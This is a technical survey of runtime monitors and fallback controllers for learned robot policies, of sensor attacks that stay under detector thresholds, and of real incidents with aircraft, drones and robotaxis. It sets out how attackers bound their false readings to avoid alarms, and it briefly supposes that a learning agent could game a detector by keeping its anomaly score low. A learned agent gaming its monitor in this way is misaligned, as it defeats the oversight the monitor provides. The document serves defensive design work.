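Suppose a robot's distance sensor freezes at 4 metres. The detector raises an alarm when the transition score exceeds 9, and the robot brakes to a halt 2 metres from a wall. Once the robot has stopped, its distance reading should stay constant, so the frozen sensor's score falls to zero. A rule that waits for three low scores then returns control after 0.3 seconds, while the sensor is still frozen.

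The learned policy then accelerates towards a wall that appears to be 4 metres away. At 2 metres per second squared, the robot reaches 1.5 metres per second before the score exceeds 9 again. By the time it brakes to a stop, it is 1.1 metres closer to the wall. On the second attempt, it hits the wall at about 1 metre per second, even if the switch takes no time. Separate thresholds do not help, because the score is zero while the robot stands still.

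The robot therefore needs evidence that a broken sensor could not produce:

- It can reverse slowly over ground it has just crossed. If it moves back by 0.5 metres, the distance reading should increase by 0.5 metres. This exposes a frozen sensor but not a constant offset.
- It can compare the reading with a second sensor or with an object at a known distance, such as its charging station. This also exposes an offset.
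- It can count alarms. After a second alarm within ten minutes, for example, it can wait for a person to inspect the sensor. An attacker who can force alarms could use this rule to keep the robot out of service (see "Attackers who keep the detector silent").

A robot whose camera produced bad estimates in heavy rain may stop under a bridge, where the images look normal again even though the rain continues a few metres further on. A low anomaly score then shows only that the camera works under the bridge, so the robot should drive slowly at first.

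The robot also needs a reliable estimate of its state before it leaves the fallback. If it has driven without a position sensor, it has to find its position again, and it should not start from an estimate that the faulty sensor has corrupted.

None of the return rules above addresses this problem. Phan and colleagues assume that both controllers know the full state, *SOTER* assumes that the decision module's inputs are enough to judge safety, and Nesti and colleagues exclude sensor faults. Retraining could make matters worse, because if a distance reading is 1.5 metres too long, the simulation may classify a dangerous command as safe, and the policy will learn from the error. The robot should therefore suspend retraining after a sensor alarm.

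### Graded responses

A robot can respond differently to different alarms. Besides slowing down at a warning threshold, it can stop using a sensor or ask a person for help, if that leaves enough time for a stronger response.

| Response | When it is suitable | When to end it |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The score passes a warning threshold | Another measurement agrees with the suspect one |
| Drop the suspect sensor | The remaining sensors are sufficient for the task, perhaps at lower speed | The sensor agrees with the others during varied movements |
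| Ask a person | The robot can wait safely for an answer | The person has checked the cause |
| Stop or start another fallback | The robot may soon be unable to recover | The robot meets all the conditions for a return |

To drop a faulty sensor, the robot has to identify which one is wrong, and its learned policy must work without it. Replacing the missing reading with a constant may create an input unlike any in the training data, so engineers have to train and test the policy with the sensor missing.

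Different alarms can also require conflicting responses. In *SOTER on ROS*, Shivakumar, Torfah and colleagues (2020) simulated two delivery robots with three monitors each. If both robots are heading for the same destination, one waits. If a robot's plan would take it outside the permitted area, it skips that destination, and if its battery is low, it drives to a charging station. A robot cannot both wait and drive to the charger, so the designers ranked the monitors by hand, with collisions first, the permitted area second and the battery third.

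The rover built by Nesti and colleagues has three safety zones, defined by the distance to the nearest obstacles. The fallback limits the speed to 1.5 metres per second in the outer zone and 1 metre per second in the middle zone. In the inner zone, the rover stops, and a person must acknowledge the stop before the learned policy can drive again. The researchers found the distances by experiment because the rover slips on the corridor floor. In a test at nearly its top speed of 3 metres per second, the rover slowed in stages and stopped before the wall.

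### Separating the fallback from the software it guards

*SOTER*'s 34 crashes show that a correct switch does not help if the fallback program does not run in time. To address this, Nesti and colleagues run two virtual machines on one circuit board. A hypervisor, a small program that runs beneath the operating systems, gives each machine its own processors and memory. One machine runs the neural network, and the other runs the switching logic and the fallback. Only the second machine can send commands to the motors.

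On the pendulum, the machine with the fallback uses a real-time operating system, which is designed to finish tasks by fixed deadlines. Every 2 milliseconds, the switching logic checks the instability index and whether the neural network has delivered a new command, so a late command can also trigger the fallback. In 10,000 measurements, sending the state to the network and getting a command back took 0.29 to 3.98 milliseconds, just within the 4-millisecond control period. When somebody pushed the pendulum, the fallback rebalanced it and then returned control.

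The switching logic uses the pendulum's current state, although a strict safety guarantee would require predicting the state one step ahead. The researchers omitted this prediction to save computing time. They argue that their estimate of the recoverable states is cautious enough without it, and the pendulum never left the recoverable states in their tests.

On the rover, the fallback uses only the laser scanner. The neural network runs on a separate machine, which has the camera and the internet connection. The two machines exchange data through two memory buffers, and each machine can write to only one of them. An attacker who takes over the neural network can therefore send bad speed commands but cannot change the fallback program or the speed limits.

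The researchers tested this by doubling the network's output, which raised its maximum speed from 1 to 2 metres per second. The rover swerved more, but the safety zones limited its speed and it reached the end of the corridor without a collision. In another test, they threw a cardboard box in front of the rover, and the fallback sent a stop command within one scan, or 0.1 seconds.

These demonstrations show that the design works on real hardware, but the paper does not report failure rates over many runs. The separation also does not protect against a faulty laser scanner, because both the neural network and the fallback use its readings.

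### Costs and dependence in constrained agents

A constrained agent's budget covers the whole episode, so the cost incurred under the fallback counts too. Suppose the budget is 25, and an average episode costs 22 while the learned policy drives and 5 while the fallback drives. The total of 27 exceeds the budget, but if training counted only the 22, the agent would appear to have room for more risk. It could even lower its recorded cost by getting into trouble early, so that the fallback takes over for the high-cost part of the episode.

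*Recovery RL* (2020) uses two policies. One maximises only the task reward, and the other takes over when a violation is likely. Compared with earlier methods, this improved the trade-off between completed tasks and violations by a factor of 2 to 20 in simulation and 3 on a physical robot. But nothing in the first policy's objective discourages unsafe behaviour, so engineers can't expect it to be safe on its own.

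Even a policy with a safety objective can come to depend on a fallback. In *Ablation Study of How Run Time Assurance Impacts the Training and Performance*, Hamilton, Dunlap and colleagues (2022) trained 880 agents to balance a pendulum or dock a spacecraft in simulation, then tested each agent with and without its safety system. The table gives success rates for one learning algorithm with a fallback that took over when it predicted that the agent's command would be unrecoverable.

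| Task | Penalty for triggering the fallback | Success with fallback | Success without |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum | No | 100% | 100% |
| Pendulum | Yes | 100% | 100% |
| Docking in two dimensions | No | 92% | 34% |
| Docking in two dimensions | Yes | 73% | 46% |
| Docking in three dimensions | No | 50% | 44% |
| Docking in three dimensions | Yes | 89% | 92% |

The dependence probably develops because, when the fallback intervenes, training without a penalty records the agent's unsafe command together with the fallback's good result. The agent then learns that the command works. Dependence did not develop in every case, and it varied between agents that differed only in their random starting values. Penalties made it less likely.

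Recording the fallback's command instead of the agent's does not solve the problem. Phan and colleagues tried this on a simulated pendulum with two learning algorithms. Both resulting policies gave an unrecoverable command in all 1,000 tests, on average about 15 steps into a 500-step test. Policies trained with penalties for such commands gave none.

Hamilton and colleagues got the most consistent results by training without a fallback and penalising violations of the safety limits. This is practical only where violations do no harm, as in a simulator. When training has to stay safe, they recommend penalising interventions by the fallback.

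Some designs deliberately rely on the safety system. In *Learning When to Act* (2026), a policy chooses each command and the time until the next one. Without a safety system, it needed 1.27 to 1.84 times as many control steps per episode as with one, and a reward for stability could not replace the safety system.

A learned policy's dependence on the fallback is particularly dangerous with an observation detector, because the detector sometimes misses an anomaly and the fallback does not take over. If the policy has learned to rely on the fallback for braking, the robot will not brake. Engineers should therefore also test the policy with the fallback switched off, in a simulator if necessary.

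The experiments by Hamilton and by Phan used triggers based on the true state. If engineers instead penalise the agent for an observation detector's alarms, the agent could avoid the penalty by keeping the anomaly score low. For example, it might drive slowly while a sensor is frozen, which lowers the transition score, or turn its camera away from unfamiliar objects. Engineers can prevent this in a simulator, where the true state is known, by penalising the agent only when its own command would have been dangerous.

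## Attackers who keep the detector silent

*Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo, 2020) cites, as an example of hijacking, a demonstration in which false GPS signals slowly drew a yacht off its intended route. An attacker can choose the size of every false reading to keep the detector's statistic below its threshold, which an ordinary sensor fault would do only by chance. The detector then raises no alarm, however long the attack lasts. The defender therefore needs to know how far the robot can deviate from its intended behavior without triggering an alarm.

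### What the attacker knows and controls

Murguia and Ruths analysed these zero-alarm attacks for systems that estimate their state with a Kalman filter. They assume the attacker knows the model of the system's motion, the filter, the commands and the detector's settings. The attacker also sees and can replace every true sensor reading at every step. The attacks change only the sensor data, so the motors still execute the controller's commands and the detector still runs correctly.

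Few real attackers would have this much knowledge and access. But a limit on the damage such an attacker can do also holds for weaker ones, so the defender doesn't have to guess what an attacker knows.

### Why tests with random faults give no such limit

Suppose a residual has a standard deviation of 0.1 metres in normal operation, and the detector raises an alarm when it exceeds 0.3 metres. A fault that adds 0.25 metres to every reading leaves the average residual below the threshold, but noise pushes about 31 percent of the first few residuals above it, so the alarm usually comes quickly. An attacker who can see the noise can compensate for it and hold the residual just under 0.3 metres. A detector that catches nearly every random fault of this size in testing could therefore still miss every such attack.

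The conformal limit on misses has the same weakness. The attacker decides what the faults that occur in service look like, so the shift term can be as large as 1, at which point the limit is useless.

### The largest error without an alarm

In one dimension, the true state $x$ and the filter's estimate $\hat x$ change according to

$$x_{k+1} = F x_k + G u_k + v_k, \qquad \hat x_{k+1} = F \hat x_k + G u_k + L r_k,$$

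where $u_k$ is the command, $v_k$ is random noise with a mean of zero, and $r_k$ is the residual. $F$ is the share of a displacement that remains after one step without control, and $L$ determines how strongly the filter reacts to the residual. Subtracting the second equation from the first removes the command and gives the estimation error $e_k = x_k - \hat x_k$:

$$e_{k+1} = F e_k - L r_k + v_k .$$

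The sensor readings affect the estimate only through $r_k$, which the attacker now controls. If the residual has a constant value $r$ and $F$ lies between 0 and 1, the mean error settles where $e = Fe - Lr$, so its size is

$$|e| = \frac{L\,|r|}{1-F}.$$

For example, suppose a carriage runs on a rail with springs that pull it back towards the centre, removing a tenth of any displacement in each step ($F = 0.9$). Let $L = 0.4$ and the standard deviation of the residual be 0.1 metres. A three-sigma test, which raises an alarm when a residual exceeds three standard deviations, permits a constant residual of 0.3 metres. The undetected error can therefore reach $0.4 \times 0.3 / (1 - 0.9) = 1.2$ metres.

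CUSUM permits less because it adds up the scores over time. With the score $z_k = r_k^2/\sigma^2$, where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation, the sum grows whenever the score exceeds the bias $b$. For $b = 1.5$, a constant residual can be at most $\sqrt{1.5} \times 0.1 = 0.12$ metres, which limits the long-run error to 0.49 metres.

The table shows how the error builds up at 10 readings a second. The last two columns are for $F = 1$, where a displacement does not shrink by itself.

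| Time since the attack began | Three-sigma test, $F=0.9$ | CUSUM, $F=0.9$ | Three-sigma test, $F=1$ | CUSUM, $F=1$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.78 m | 0.32 m | 1.2 m | 0.49 m |
| 2 s | 1.05 m | 0.43 m | 2.4 m | 0.98 m |
| 5 s | 1.19 m | 0.49 m | 6.0 m | 2.4 m |
| Long run | 1.2 m | 0.49 m | No limit | No limit |

The CUSUM figures do not include the extra error from the first false reading, which can be larger than the later ones because the sum usually starts well below its threshold $\tau$. With $\tau = 10$, the first residual could be as high as $\sqrt{11.5} = 3.4$ standard deviations, which adds about 0.14 metres to the error. For $F = 0.9$, this extra error shrinks by a tenth per step. To exploit it fully, an attacker must know the current value of the sum, which the system does not send over its network. Murguia and Ruths count this as a security advantage of CUSUM over tests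 of single readings.

They also prove limits for systems with several states and sensors. The long-run limit for the single-reading test is $\sqrt{\alpha/b}$ times the limit for CUSUM, where $\alpha$ is the threshold on $z_k$ and $b$ is the CUSUM bias. In their simulation of a chemical reactor with three sensors, they set both detectors to a false-alarm rate of 2 percent per step and used a bias of 6, which gave a ratio of 1.28. A bias of 3.15 would raise the ratio to about 1.8, but keeping the same false-alarm rate would require raising the CUSUM threshold from 4.1 to 12.3, which would allow a larger first reading without an alarm.

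### Safety margins for undetectable errors

A safety margin has to cover the largest error that can go undetected, as well as ordinary noise. The carriage's controller must keep the estimated position an extra 1.2 metres from the end of the rail if the detector uses the three-sigma test, or about 0.5 metres if it uses CUSUM and the effect of the first reading has faded.

A wheeled robot's position is a harder case because no spring pulls the robot back, so $F = 1$. Feedback control does not help, since the controller responds to the false estimate rather than the true position. The robot in the earlier examples needs 1 metre to brake and starts braking 1.2 metres from the wall. With the values above, the three-sigma test would let an attacker use up the spare 0.2 metres in two steps. CUSUM would delay this by only a few steps, and no fixed margin is large enough if the attack can last indefinitely.

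The error stays limited if the robot regularly gets its position from a source the attacker cannot alter. If it passes a trusted marker every 2 seconds and resets its estimate there, the undetected error under CUSUM reaches about 1.1 metres before the next marker, including the effect of a large first reading. The designer can also lower $L$, which makes the estimate less sensitive to false readings but slower to respond to true ones.

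Fallback-Safe MPC needs the same allowance in its perception error set, which covered only 5 centimetres for the simulated drone. An attacker who could shift the drone's position estimate by half a metre without raising an alarm would violate the assumption behind the method's safety proof. A larger error set would make the assumption hold again, but the drone might then find no safe plan for crossing the road.

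### Tests for residuals that are not random

Normal residuals are positive about as often as negative and follow no pattern, but an attacker who wants to push a robot in one direction has to push the residuals in one direction too. Bonczek, Gao and Bezzo therefore added two tests of randomness to detectors that check only the size of the residuals.

The Wilcoxon signed-rank test ranks the last $\ell$ residuals by absolute value and compares the rank sum of the positive residuals with that of the negative ones. The two sums should be similar in normal operation. The second test counts how often the sequence of residuals changes between rising and falling. Too many or too few changes suggest a pattern.

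The first test limits how many residuals an attacker can hold at the detector's threshold. Suppose a share $\beta$ of the residuals are positive and at the threshold, and the rest are tiny and negative. The rank sums are equal when $(1-\beta)^2 = 1/2$, so $\beta$ is about 29 percent. Bonczek and colleagues prove that the permitted share approaches this value as the window grows, whatever the false-alarm rate. For a window of 100 residuals and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, their formula gives 37 percent, which would reduce the carriage's average undetected error under the three-sigma test from 1.2 to about 0.44 metres.

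This reduces the average error but not necessarily the largest one. The Wilcoxon test ignores the order of the residuals, and 37 consecutive residuals at the threshold would still produce an error of almost 1.2 metres. The CUSUM from the example would raise an alarm after two such residuals, so the randomness tests are best used alongside it.

The researchers simulated two attacks on the speed sensor of a ground vehicle. The first shifted the average of the residuals and made them less variable, and the second gave them a repeating pattern. All the detectors had a target false-alarm rate of 5 percent per step.

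| Share of steps with an alarm | No attack | Shifted residuals | Repeating pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold on single residuals | 5.2% | 3.9% | 5.0% |
| CUSUM | 3.4% | 3.6% | 5.0% |
| Wilcoxon test | 3.9% | 99.8% | 3.8% |
| Test for rising and falling | 4.9% | 5.1% | 100% |

The researchers designed both attacks not to raise the alarm rate of the size-based detectors. Neither of these detectors reacted, and each randomness test detected only one of the attacks.

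They repeated the experiment on a real vehicle, which drove between four goals at 0.15 metres per second and had to avoid an area marked with red tape. Two attacks falsified its heading angle. The threshold detector missed both, while the alarm rate of the matching randomness test rose each time. This shows that the tests can recognise such attacks on real hardware, but the vehicle still entered the forbidden area in both runs, so the experiment does not show that they can prevent harm. Preventing harm is difficult partly because a single alarm is weak evidence of an attack at a 5 percent false-alarm rate, so the method treats a sensor as compromised only when its alarm rate over another window of readings is too high. In the simulation, that window covered 100 readings, or 5 seconds, during which a robot at 2 metres per second travels 10 metres.

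*Memoryless Cumulative Sign Detector for Stealthy CPS Sensor Attacks* (Bonczek and Bezzo, 2020) describes a related detector, CUSIGN, that needs no stored window. It keeps a running count that goes up by one when the score is above a reference value and down by one when it is below. A second count tracks changes in the other direction. If the reference is the median and the alarm comes at a count of 3, the first count raises an alarm every 12 steps on average in normal operation, but every 3 steps if an attack keeps the score above the median. Operators again have to watch the alarm rate rather than single alarms. Bonczek and Bezzo tested CUSIGN together with CUSUM, only in simulation.

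### Independent sensors and physical limits

A sensor that the attacker cannot falsify limits the error more directly. Suppose the wheeled robot has a second distance sensor of this kind, and both sensors have independent errors with a standard deviation of 0.1 metres, so the difference between their readings has a standard deviation of about 0.14 metres. If the detector raises an alarm when the readings differ by more than three of these standard deviations, the attacker can falsify the first reading by only about 0.42 metres without raising the alarm, apart from the second sensor's own noise, and the error no longer accumulates, even with $F = 1$.

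This works only if the attacker cannot reach both sensors. Two sensors on one data network may fail independently and still be open to the same intruder. With more sensors, a robot can tolerate some false ones. Bonczek and colleagues cite a method that reconstructs the state as long as fewer than half of the sensors are compromised. Bonczek and Bezzo cite another method that encodes the sensor outputs in a way the attacker does not know, so the attacker lacks some of the knowledge that the worst-case analysis assumes.

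Checking readings against physical limits also helps detect crude falsification, such as a distance reading that jumps by 1.5 metres. But false readings that change gradually can stay within every limit. The checks are more useful when they compare a doubtful signal with a trustworthy one. If an attack shifts the position estimate by 0.12 metres per step, the estimate will differ from an unaltered wheel count by 1.2 metres after ten steps, which take one second.

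### Attacks on learned policies

The limits above depend on a linear model of the system, which a learned policy with camera images rarely has. Franzmeyer, McAleer and colleagues (2022), in *Illusory Attacks*, instead studied what any detector could learn from an agent's observations and actions. They compared the probability distribution of normal sequences, $\rho$, with that of sequences under attack, $\rho_{\text{attack}}$, and limited the attacker to

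$$\mathrm{KL}(\rho \,\|\, \rho_{\text{attack}}) \le \epsilon ,$$

where KL is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure of evidence used earlier to calculate the shortest detection delay. If $\epsilon$ is zero, the two distributions are identical and no detector that uses only this sequence can do better than guessing.

A one-step example shows that such an attack can still do harm. An environment starts in state A with probability 1/3 and in state B with probability 2/3, and the agent must choose the action that suits the state. If the attacker always swaps the two observations, the agent always chooses wrongly and its average reward falls from 1 to 0. But the agent then observes A in two thirds of episodes instead of one third, which a detector can flag. If the attacker replaces every A with B but only half of the Bs with A, the agent observes each state as often as before. It then chooses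 correctly in only a third of episodes, and its average reward is 1/6.

The attack stays hidden because the starting state is random and the detector receives no other data that depends on it. A second, uncompromised sensor would reveal the swaps. The reward would also reveal them, but the researchers assume the agent cannot observe it during operation. A robot that can check whether its actions had the intended result therefore has evidence that this analysis leaves out.

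Even a detectable attack may last a long time. If each episode under attack provides 0.1 units of evidence and operators accept one false alarm per 1,000 episodes, the detector needs about $\ln(1000)/0.1 = 69$ episodes on average. (This assumes that the attack stays the same and that $\epsilon$ is small enough for the direction of the comparison not to matter.)

In simulated control tasks, Franzmeyer and colleagues found that attacks with such a limit were much harder to detect automatically than earlier ones. People in a small study also had trouble noticing them, because the false observations seemed to follow the laws of motion. The researchers conclude that software defences alone may not be enough and recommend protecting the hardware and the system as a whole.

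#### Repairing observations after an alarm

Some defences replace a suspicious observation and let the policy continue. Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) trained two autoencoders for this in *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*. The first raises an alarm when its reconstruction error is too large, and the second then estimates the true observation. The policy does not change, so the defence preserved 91 to 100 percent of the normal reward in five simulated walking and running tasks.

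One attack reduced the reward of a four-legged robot from about 5,800 to 603, and the defence raised it to 3,516. When the researchers then gave the attacker access to both autoencoders, the defended robot's reward fell by 28 percent, to about 2,500. This was the largest drop in the 40 combinations of task, learning algorithm and attack.

That 28 percent is not a worst case. In 23 of the 40 combinations, attacks that took the defence into account left the policy with a higher reward than attacks that ignored it. An attacker who knows about the defence can always use the simpler attack, so these adaptive attacks were clearly not the best available. Xiong and colleagues attribute the result to randomness in the autoencoders and to the difficulty of fooling the policy and the detector together, but a stronger method could overcome both.

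The experiment measured reward but not safety cost, and Liu and colleagues showed that an attack can raise both. The repaired observation also cannot serve as a fallback measurement in a safety case, because the software computes it from readings the attacker may have falsified.

Training the policy itself to resist attacks has had mixed results for constrained agents. In *Demonstration-Guided Observation Attacks on Black-Box Safe Reinforcement Learning Controllers for Robotic Systems*, Fan, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found that penalising large changes in the policy's actions reduced the safety cost under attack but sacrificed some reward, and that training on attacked observations gave inconsistent protection.

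### Certified limits

A certificate doesn't depend on how clever the attacker is, because it covers every possible change to the observations up to a given size. *Certifying Safety in Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial Perturbation Attacks* (Wu, Sibai and Vorobeychik, 2022) develops a certificate for safety instead of reward. Its policy uses one neural network to estimate the positions of other vehicles from an image and a second network to choose an action from those positions.

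The certification works in three stages:

1. Compute all the position estimates that the first network could produce if every pixel changed by at most $\epsilon$.
2. Compute all the actions that the second network could choose for those estimates.
3. Simulate every sequence of such actions and check whether any of them leads to an unsafe state.

If none of the possible action sequences reaches an unsafe state, the policy is safe from that starting state for the number of steps simulated, and the program tries a larger $\epsilon$. The number of possible sequences grows quickly with the number of steps, but most small changes to an image don't change the action, so for 15 steps the program had to examine less than 0.001 percent of the full tree of action sequences.

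Wu and colleagues tested policies in three simulated driving scenarios, where a car was unsafe if it collided or came within one distance unit of another vehicle. Policies with ordinary training or standard training against attacks received no meaningful certificate. A new method that trained both networks to withstand disturbances gave the best balance between certified safety and normal reward.

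The certificates cover only 5 to 15 steps and require a simulator that predicts exactly what each action will do. The disturbances used in training also changed each pixel by at most 3 of its 255 brightness levels. A printed patch on the back of a truck changes fewer pixels but alters them much more.

A certificate and a detector can make up for each other's limits if the certificate covers every error the detector might miss. In the example, a carriage controller that is provably safe with position errors of up to 0.7 metres would tolerate everything that CUSUM might miss, including the effect of a large first reading. If the certificate covered errors only up to 0.3 metres, errors between 0.3 metres and the detector's limit could cause an accident without an alarm.

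### Attacks that trigger the fallback

An attacker can also cause an alarm on purpose, which takes much less knowledge than avoiding one. One absurd reading may be enough to stop a robot. Raising the threshold does not prevent this, because the attacker can exceed any threshold, and it lets silent attacks cause larger errors. Raising the carriage's threshold from three to five standard deviations would increase the undetectable error from 1.2 to 2 metres.

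If the fallback is safe everywhere, an attacker who triggers it can only interrupt the robot's work. The danger is greater if the fallback is safe only on average. Suppose stopping is dangerous on 1 percent of a delivery robot's route, such as where it crosses a tram line. About 1 in 100 random false alarms would stop the robot there, but an attacker can time every false alarm for the crossing. Calculations that weigh false alarms against misses must therefore use the harm of a stop at the worst moment. Fallback-Safe MPC always has a safe plan ready, so the timing of the alarm does not matter as long as the earlier estimates were within the normal range.

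A silent attack may already have shifted those estimates by the time the detector raises an alarm, so the fallback would start from an incorrect position estimate. This is another reason to include the undetectable error in the fallback's safety margin and to use only sensors that are hard to falsify during the fallback.

The rules for returning to the learned policy need similar care. If a robot waits for an inspection after its second alarm in ten minutes, an attacker can put it out of service with two false readings. If it returns automatically, the attacker can repeatedly make it stop and start.

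Dropping only the suspect sensor can avoid both problems, but if the attacker controls the sensor the designers chose to trust, the robot discards the correct reading. The trusted sensor should therefore be the one hardest to reach from outside, such as a wheel encoder wired directly to the fallback controller, even if another sensor is more accurate.

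## Evidence from aircraft, cars and robots in service

Most of the detectors described so far have run only in simulators and laboratories. Aircraft, robotaxis and delivery drones in service also switch to a fallback when something looks wrong, but the checks that operators and investigators describe are mostly simpler, such as comparing the readings of two sensors or comparing a predicted path with a map. These checks have saved aircraft, but they have also missed anomalies and caused needless braking. In several cases, a response was warranted but the fallback itself caused the damage.

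### Alarms that saved the vehicle

In May 2016, an F-16 student pilot lost consciousness in a hard turn over Arizona, and his aircraft fell from over 17,000 feet to less than 8,000 in under 10 seconds. He could not respond to the recorded warning to pull up or to three radio calls from his instructor, who was flying nearby. As Hobbs and colleagues recount, the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS) then rolled the aircraft level and pulled it out of the dive less than 3,000 feet above the ground.

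Auto GCAS predicts the path the aircraft would follow if the recovery manoeuvre began now, and compares it with stored terrain heights plus a safety buffer. If the path touches the buffer, the system rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. It keeps control until the aircraft is on a clear course.

The F-16's Auto GCAS uses a state-based trigger, which worked in 2016 because the sensors still functioned when the pilot failed. Separate hardware and software tests, called System Wide Integrity Management, check the equipment that Auto GCAS depends on and block the automatic recovery if they detect a failure. The F-16's record is good evidence for the Simplex architecture, but it provides little evidence about detecting unfamiliar observations.

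The engineers also had to decide how late the system could intervene. In a 1995 study, pilots flew towards the ground at various angles and speeds and started a recovery when they no longer felt comfortable waiting. From the results, the engineers decided that an intervention is not a nuisance if waiting another 1.5 seconds would make the recovery scrape the ground, because an alert pilot would already have pulled up. The student's aircraft was falling at more than 900 feet per second on average, so 1.5 seconds corresponded to at least 1,350 feet of height.

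Auto GCAS can wait because it calculates in advance when a recovery will become impossible. An observation detector cannot time its alarm this way. A robot with a frozen distance sensor, for example, would have to make that calculation from the frozen reading, so it has to act as soon as the evidence of a fault is strong enough.

The Air Force Research Laboratory's *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* reports that the system has saved 11 aircraft and 12 pilots since September 2014. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* lists 12 aircraft and 13 pilots, so the manufacturer's count probably includes one later save.

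Amazon's MK30 delivery drone, which has six propellers and carries up to 5 pounds, has a fallback called a safe contingent landing. The drone switches from forward to vertical flight, uses its onboard perception system to look for a clear spot and lands there. According to FLYING's *NTSB Will Not Investigate Amazon Drone Incident in Texas*, an MK30 clipped an internet cable in Waco on 18 November 2025 as it climbed away from a customer's backyard. It then made a safe contingent landing with damaged propellers, and nobody was hurt. The fallback limited the damage after the drone had failed to avoid the cable.

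### Missed anomalies

NASA's Ingenuity helicopter flew the last part of its sixth flight on Mars, on 22 May 2021, with faulty navigation data. NASA's *Surviving an In-Flight Anomaly*, by the helicopter's chief pilot, Håvard Grip, explains what happened. An inertial sensor measures acceleration and rotation, and the navigation software adds up these measurements to estimate the helicopter's position, speed and tilt. Small errors in the measurements add up too, so the software corrects the estimate using images from a downward-facing camera, which takes 30 a second. It uses each image's timestamp to predict where known ground features should appear, then corrects its estimate using the difference between the features' predicted and actual positions.

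About 54 seconds into the flight, a glitch deleted one image and gave all later images the wrong time. Grip does not state how large the timing error was. If it was one frame, or 0.033 seconds, the helicopter would have moved about 13 centimetres at its planned speed of 4 metres per second. The software treated the resulting differences as navigation errors and kept correcting for them, and the helicopter began to swing back and forth, tilting by more than 20 degrees.

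The navigation algorithm did not detect the timing fault, according to IEEE Spectrum. Timestamps normally reveal delayed readings, but on Mars the timestamps were wrong. A separate count of images taken and received might have shown that one was missing.

Ingenuity survived partly because its designers had given the controller a wide margin for errors, including timing errors. They had also programmed the helicopter to ignore its camera in the last phase of every descent and rely on its inertial sensor, so that its motion estimate would stay smooth. The swinging stopped once that phase began, and the helicopter landed within about 5 metres of its target. The helicopter switched to this fallback on schedule, not in response to an alarm. An earlier switch might have stopped the swinging sooner, but with a larger position error, because the inertial estimate would have gone uncorrected for longer.

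Two Amazon MK30 drones crashed at the company's test range in Oregon on 16 December 2024, as they were coming in to land after dropping their packages. The first cut power to its propellers 217 feet (66 metres) above the ground, and the second did the same four minutes later at 183 feet. Claims Journal's *Amazon Removed Backup Landing Sensors Before Drone Crashes* (2025), a reprinted Bloomberg report, attributes the crashes to false readings from the lidar, a laser sensor that measures altitude, which led the software to register a landing and shut down the motors. RecallCheck's *AMAZON.COM SERVICES LLC MK30* reproduces the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) finding for one of the crashes, an improper altitude indication from a recent software update.

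The accounts differ on the weather. Bloomberg reported that the drones were flying in light rain and that the update had made the lidar more sensitive to it. FLYING, citing the NTSB's final report, says there was no rain in the area that day. Both trace the crashes to false altitude readings during tests of new software.

The previous model, the MK27, had two metal prongs called squat switches that the ground pushed in on landing. Its software registered a landing only if at least two of the three sensors (the lidar and the two switches) detected one. In the air, two working switches would therefore have overridden a false lidar reading. Amazon removed the switches from the MK30. It rejects the suggestion that they would have prevented the crashes, and says it had found other ways to replicate what the switches did. Amazon has since changed the altitude system to combine several sensor inputs,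 but it declined to tell Bloomberg, Claims Journal's source, how the new checks work.

Switching off the motors is safe once a drone has landed, as in the simulated road-crossing example, but it destroys a drone in the air. A robot therefore needs to check an independent sensor before any transition that is irreversible or dangerous in the wrong place, even if the usual sensor almost always works.

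In October 2025, two MK30 drones hit the boom of the same crane in Tolleson, Arizona. The crane's operator was still investigating the first impact when the second drone arrived. The NTSB's preliminary reports did not establish why the drones failed to avoid the boom. The first drone's last reported altitude was about 200 feet, as planned.

In both pairs of crashes, the second drone repeated the failure of the first within minutes. By monitoring the whole fleet, an operator can sometimes detect a problem that each drone misses, for example by noticing that contact with one drone has ended unexpectedly, and then halt the other flights. Doing so might have saved the second drone at the crane. In December, ordering the second drone to land would not have helped, because the fault affected the drones during landing. It would have needed a different fallback, such as staying in the air while engineers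 checked its altitude by other means.

### Needless alarms

Zoox's robotaxis sometimes braked hard without good reason. In a recall report quoted by NHTSA, the US road-safety regulator, Zoox acknowledged that the software may have "incorrectly anticipated a collision". Unnecessary hard braking increases the risk that the vehicle behind will hit the robotaxi. Zoox had updated the software on all affected vehicles by 7 November 2024, and NHTSA closed its inquiry after Zoox presented data showing that the update had solved the problem.

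Braking gently in response to a weak alarm can prevent a rear-end collision that an emergency stop would cause. Suppose a robotaxi is travelling at 13 metres per second and a car follows 13 metres behind at the same speed. If the robotaxi brakes at 8 metres per second squared, it stops after 11 metres. The driver behind reacts after 1.5 seconds and brakes equally hard, so the car needs 30 metres to stop but has only 24. If the robotaxi brakes at 3 metres per second squared instead, it stops after 28 metres, and the car behind has 41 metres for the same 30-metre stop. Gentle braking is suitable only while the road ahead of the robotaxi is clear for long enough, because it takes 17 metres more than the emergency stop.

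According to Hobbs and colleagues, the designers of Auto GCAS required it, in order of priority, to do no harm, not to interfere, and to prevent collisions. *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System design, integration, & flight test* likewise ranks avoiding nuisance warnings above recovering the aircraft.

Auto GCAS followed an earlier system that only warned the pilot. A former F-16 pilot writes in Fighter Sweep that those warnings usually came late or when the aircraft was very low, and that the system sometimes gave false commands to pull up. During the development of Auto GCAS, one pilot indicated that a single false recovery would probably lead pilots to switch the system off. From 2010, the air force's test squadron at Edwards Air Force Base adjusted the path predictions, altitude buffers and recovery manoeuvres, partly to reduce nuisance activations. Pilots can also turn the system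 off or, for low flying, choose a mode with smaller buffers and less protection.

This order of priorities suits an aircraft whose pilot can nearly always avoid the ground. Hobbs and colleagues contrast it with lift doors, where failing to detect a person in the doorway is far worse than reopening needlessly. For a robot controlled by an unverified policy, missing an anomaly may also be worse than a false alarm, provided the fallback is as harmless as reopening a door.

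### Correct alarms followed by a harmful fallback

An automated car's fallback usually aims for a minimal risk condition, which is officially defined in J3016, a recommended practice of the standards organisation SAE. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, quotes the definition's main elements, a "stable stopped" condition "to reduce the risk of crash". He points out that the risk does not have to be minimal in any objective sense, and that J3016 disclaims safety as part of its scope. The definition is therefore much weaker than that of a recovery region, where the robot has to stay safe indefinitely.

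#### Cruise's pullover

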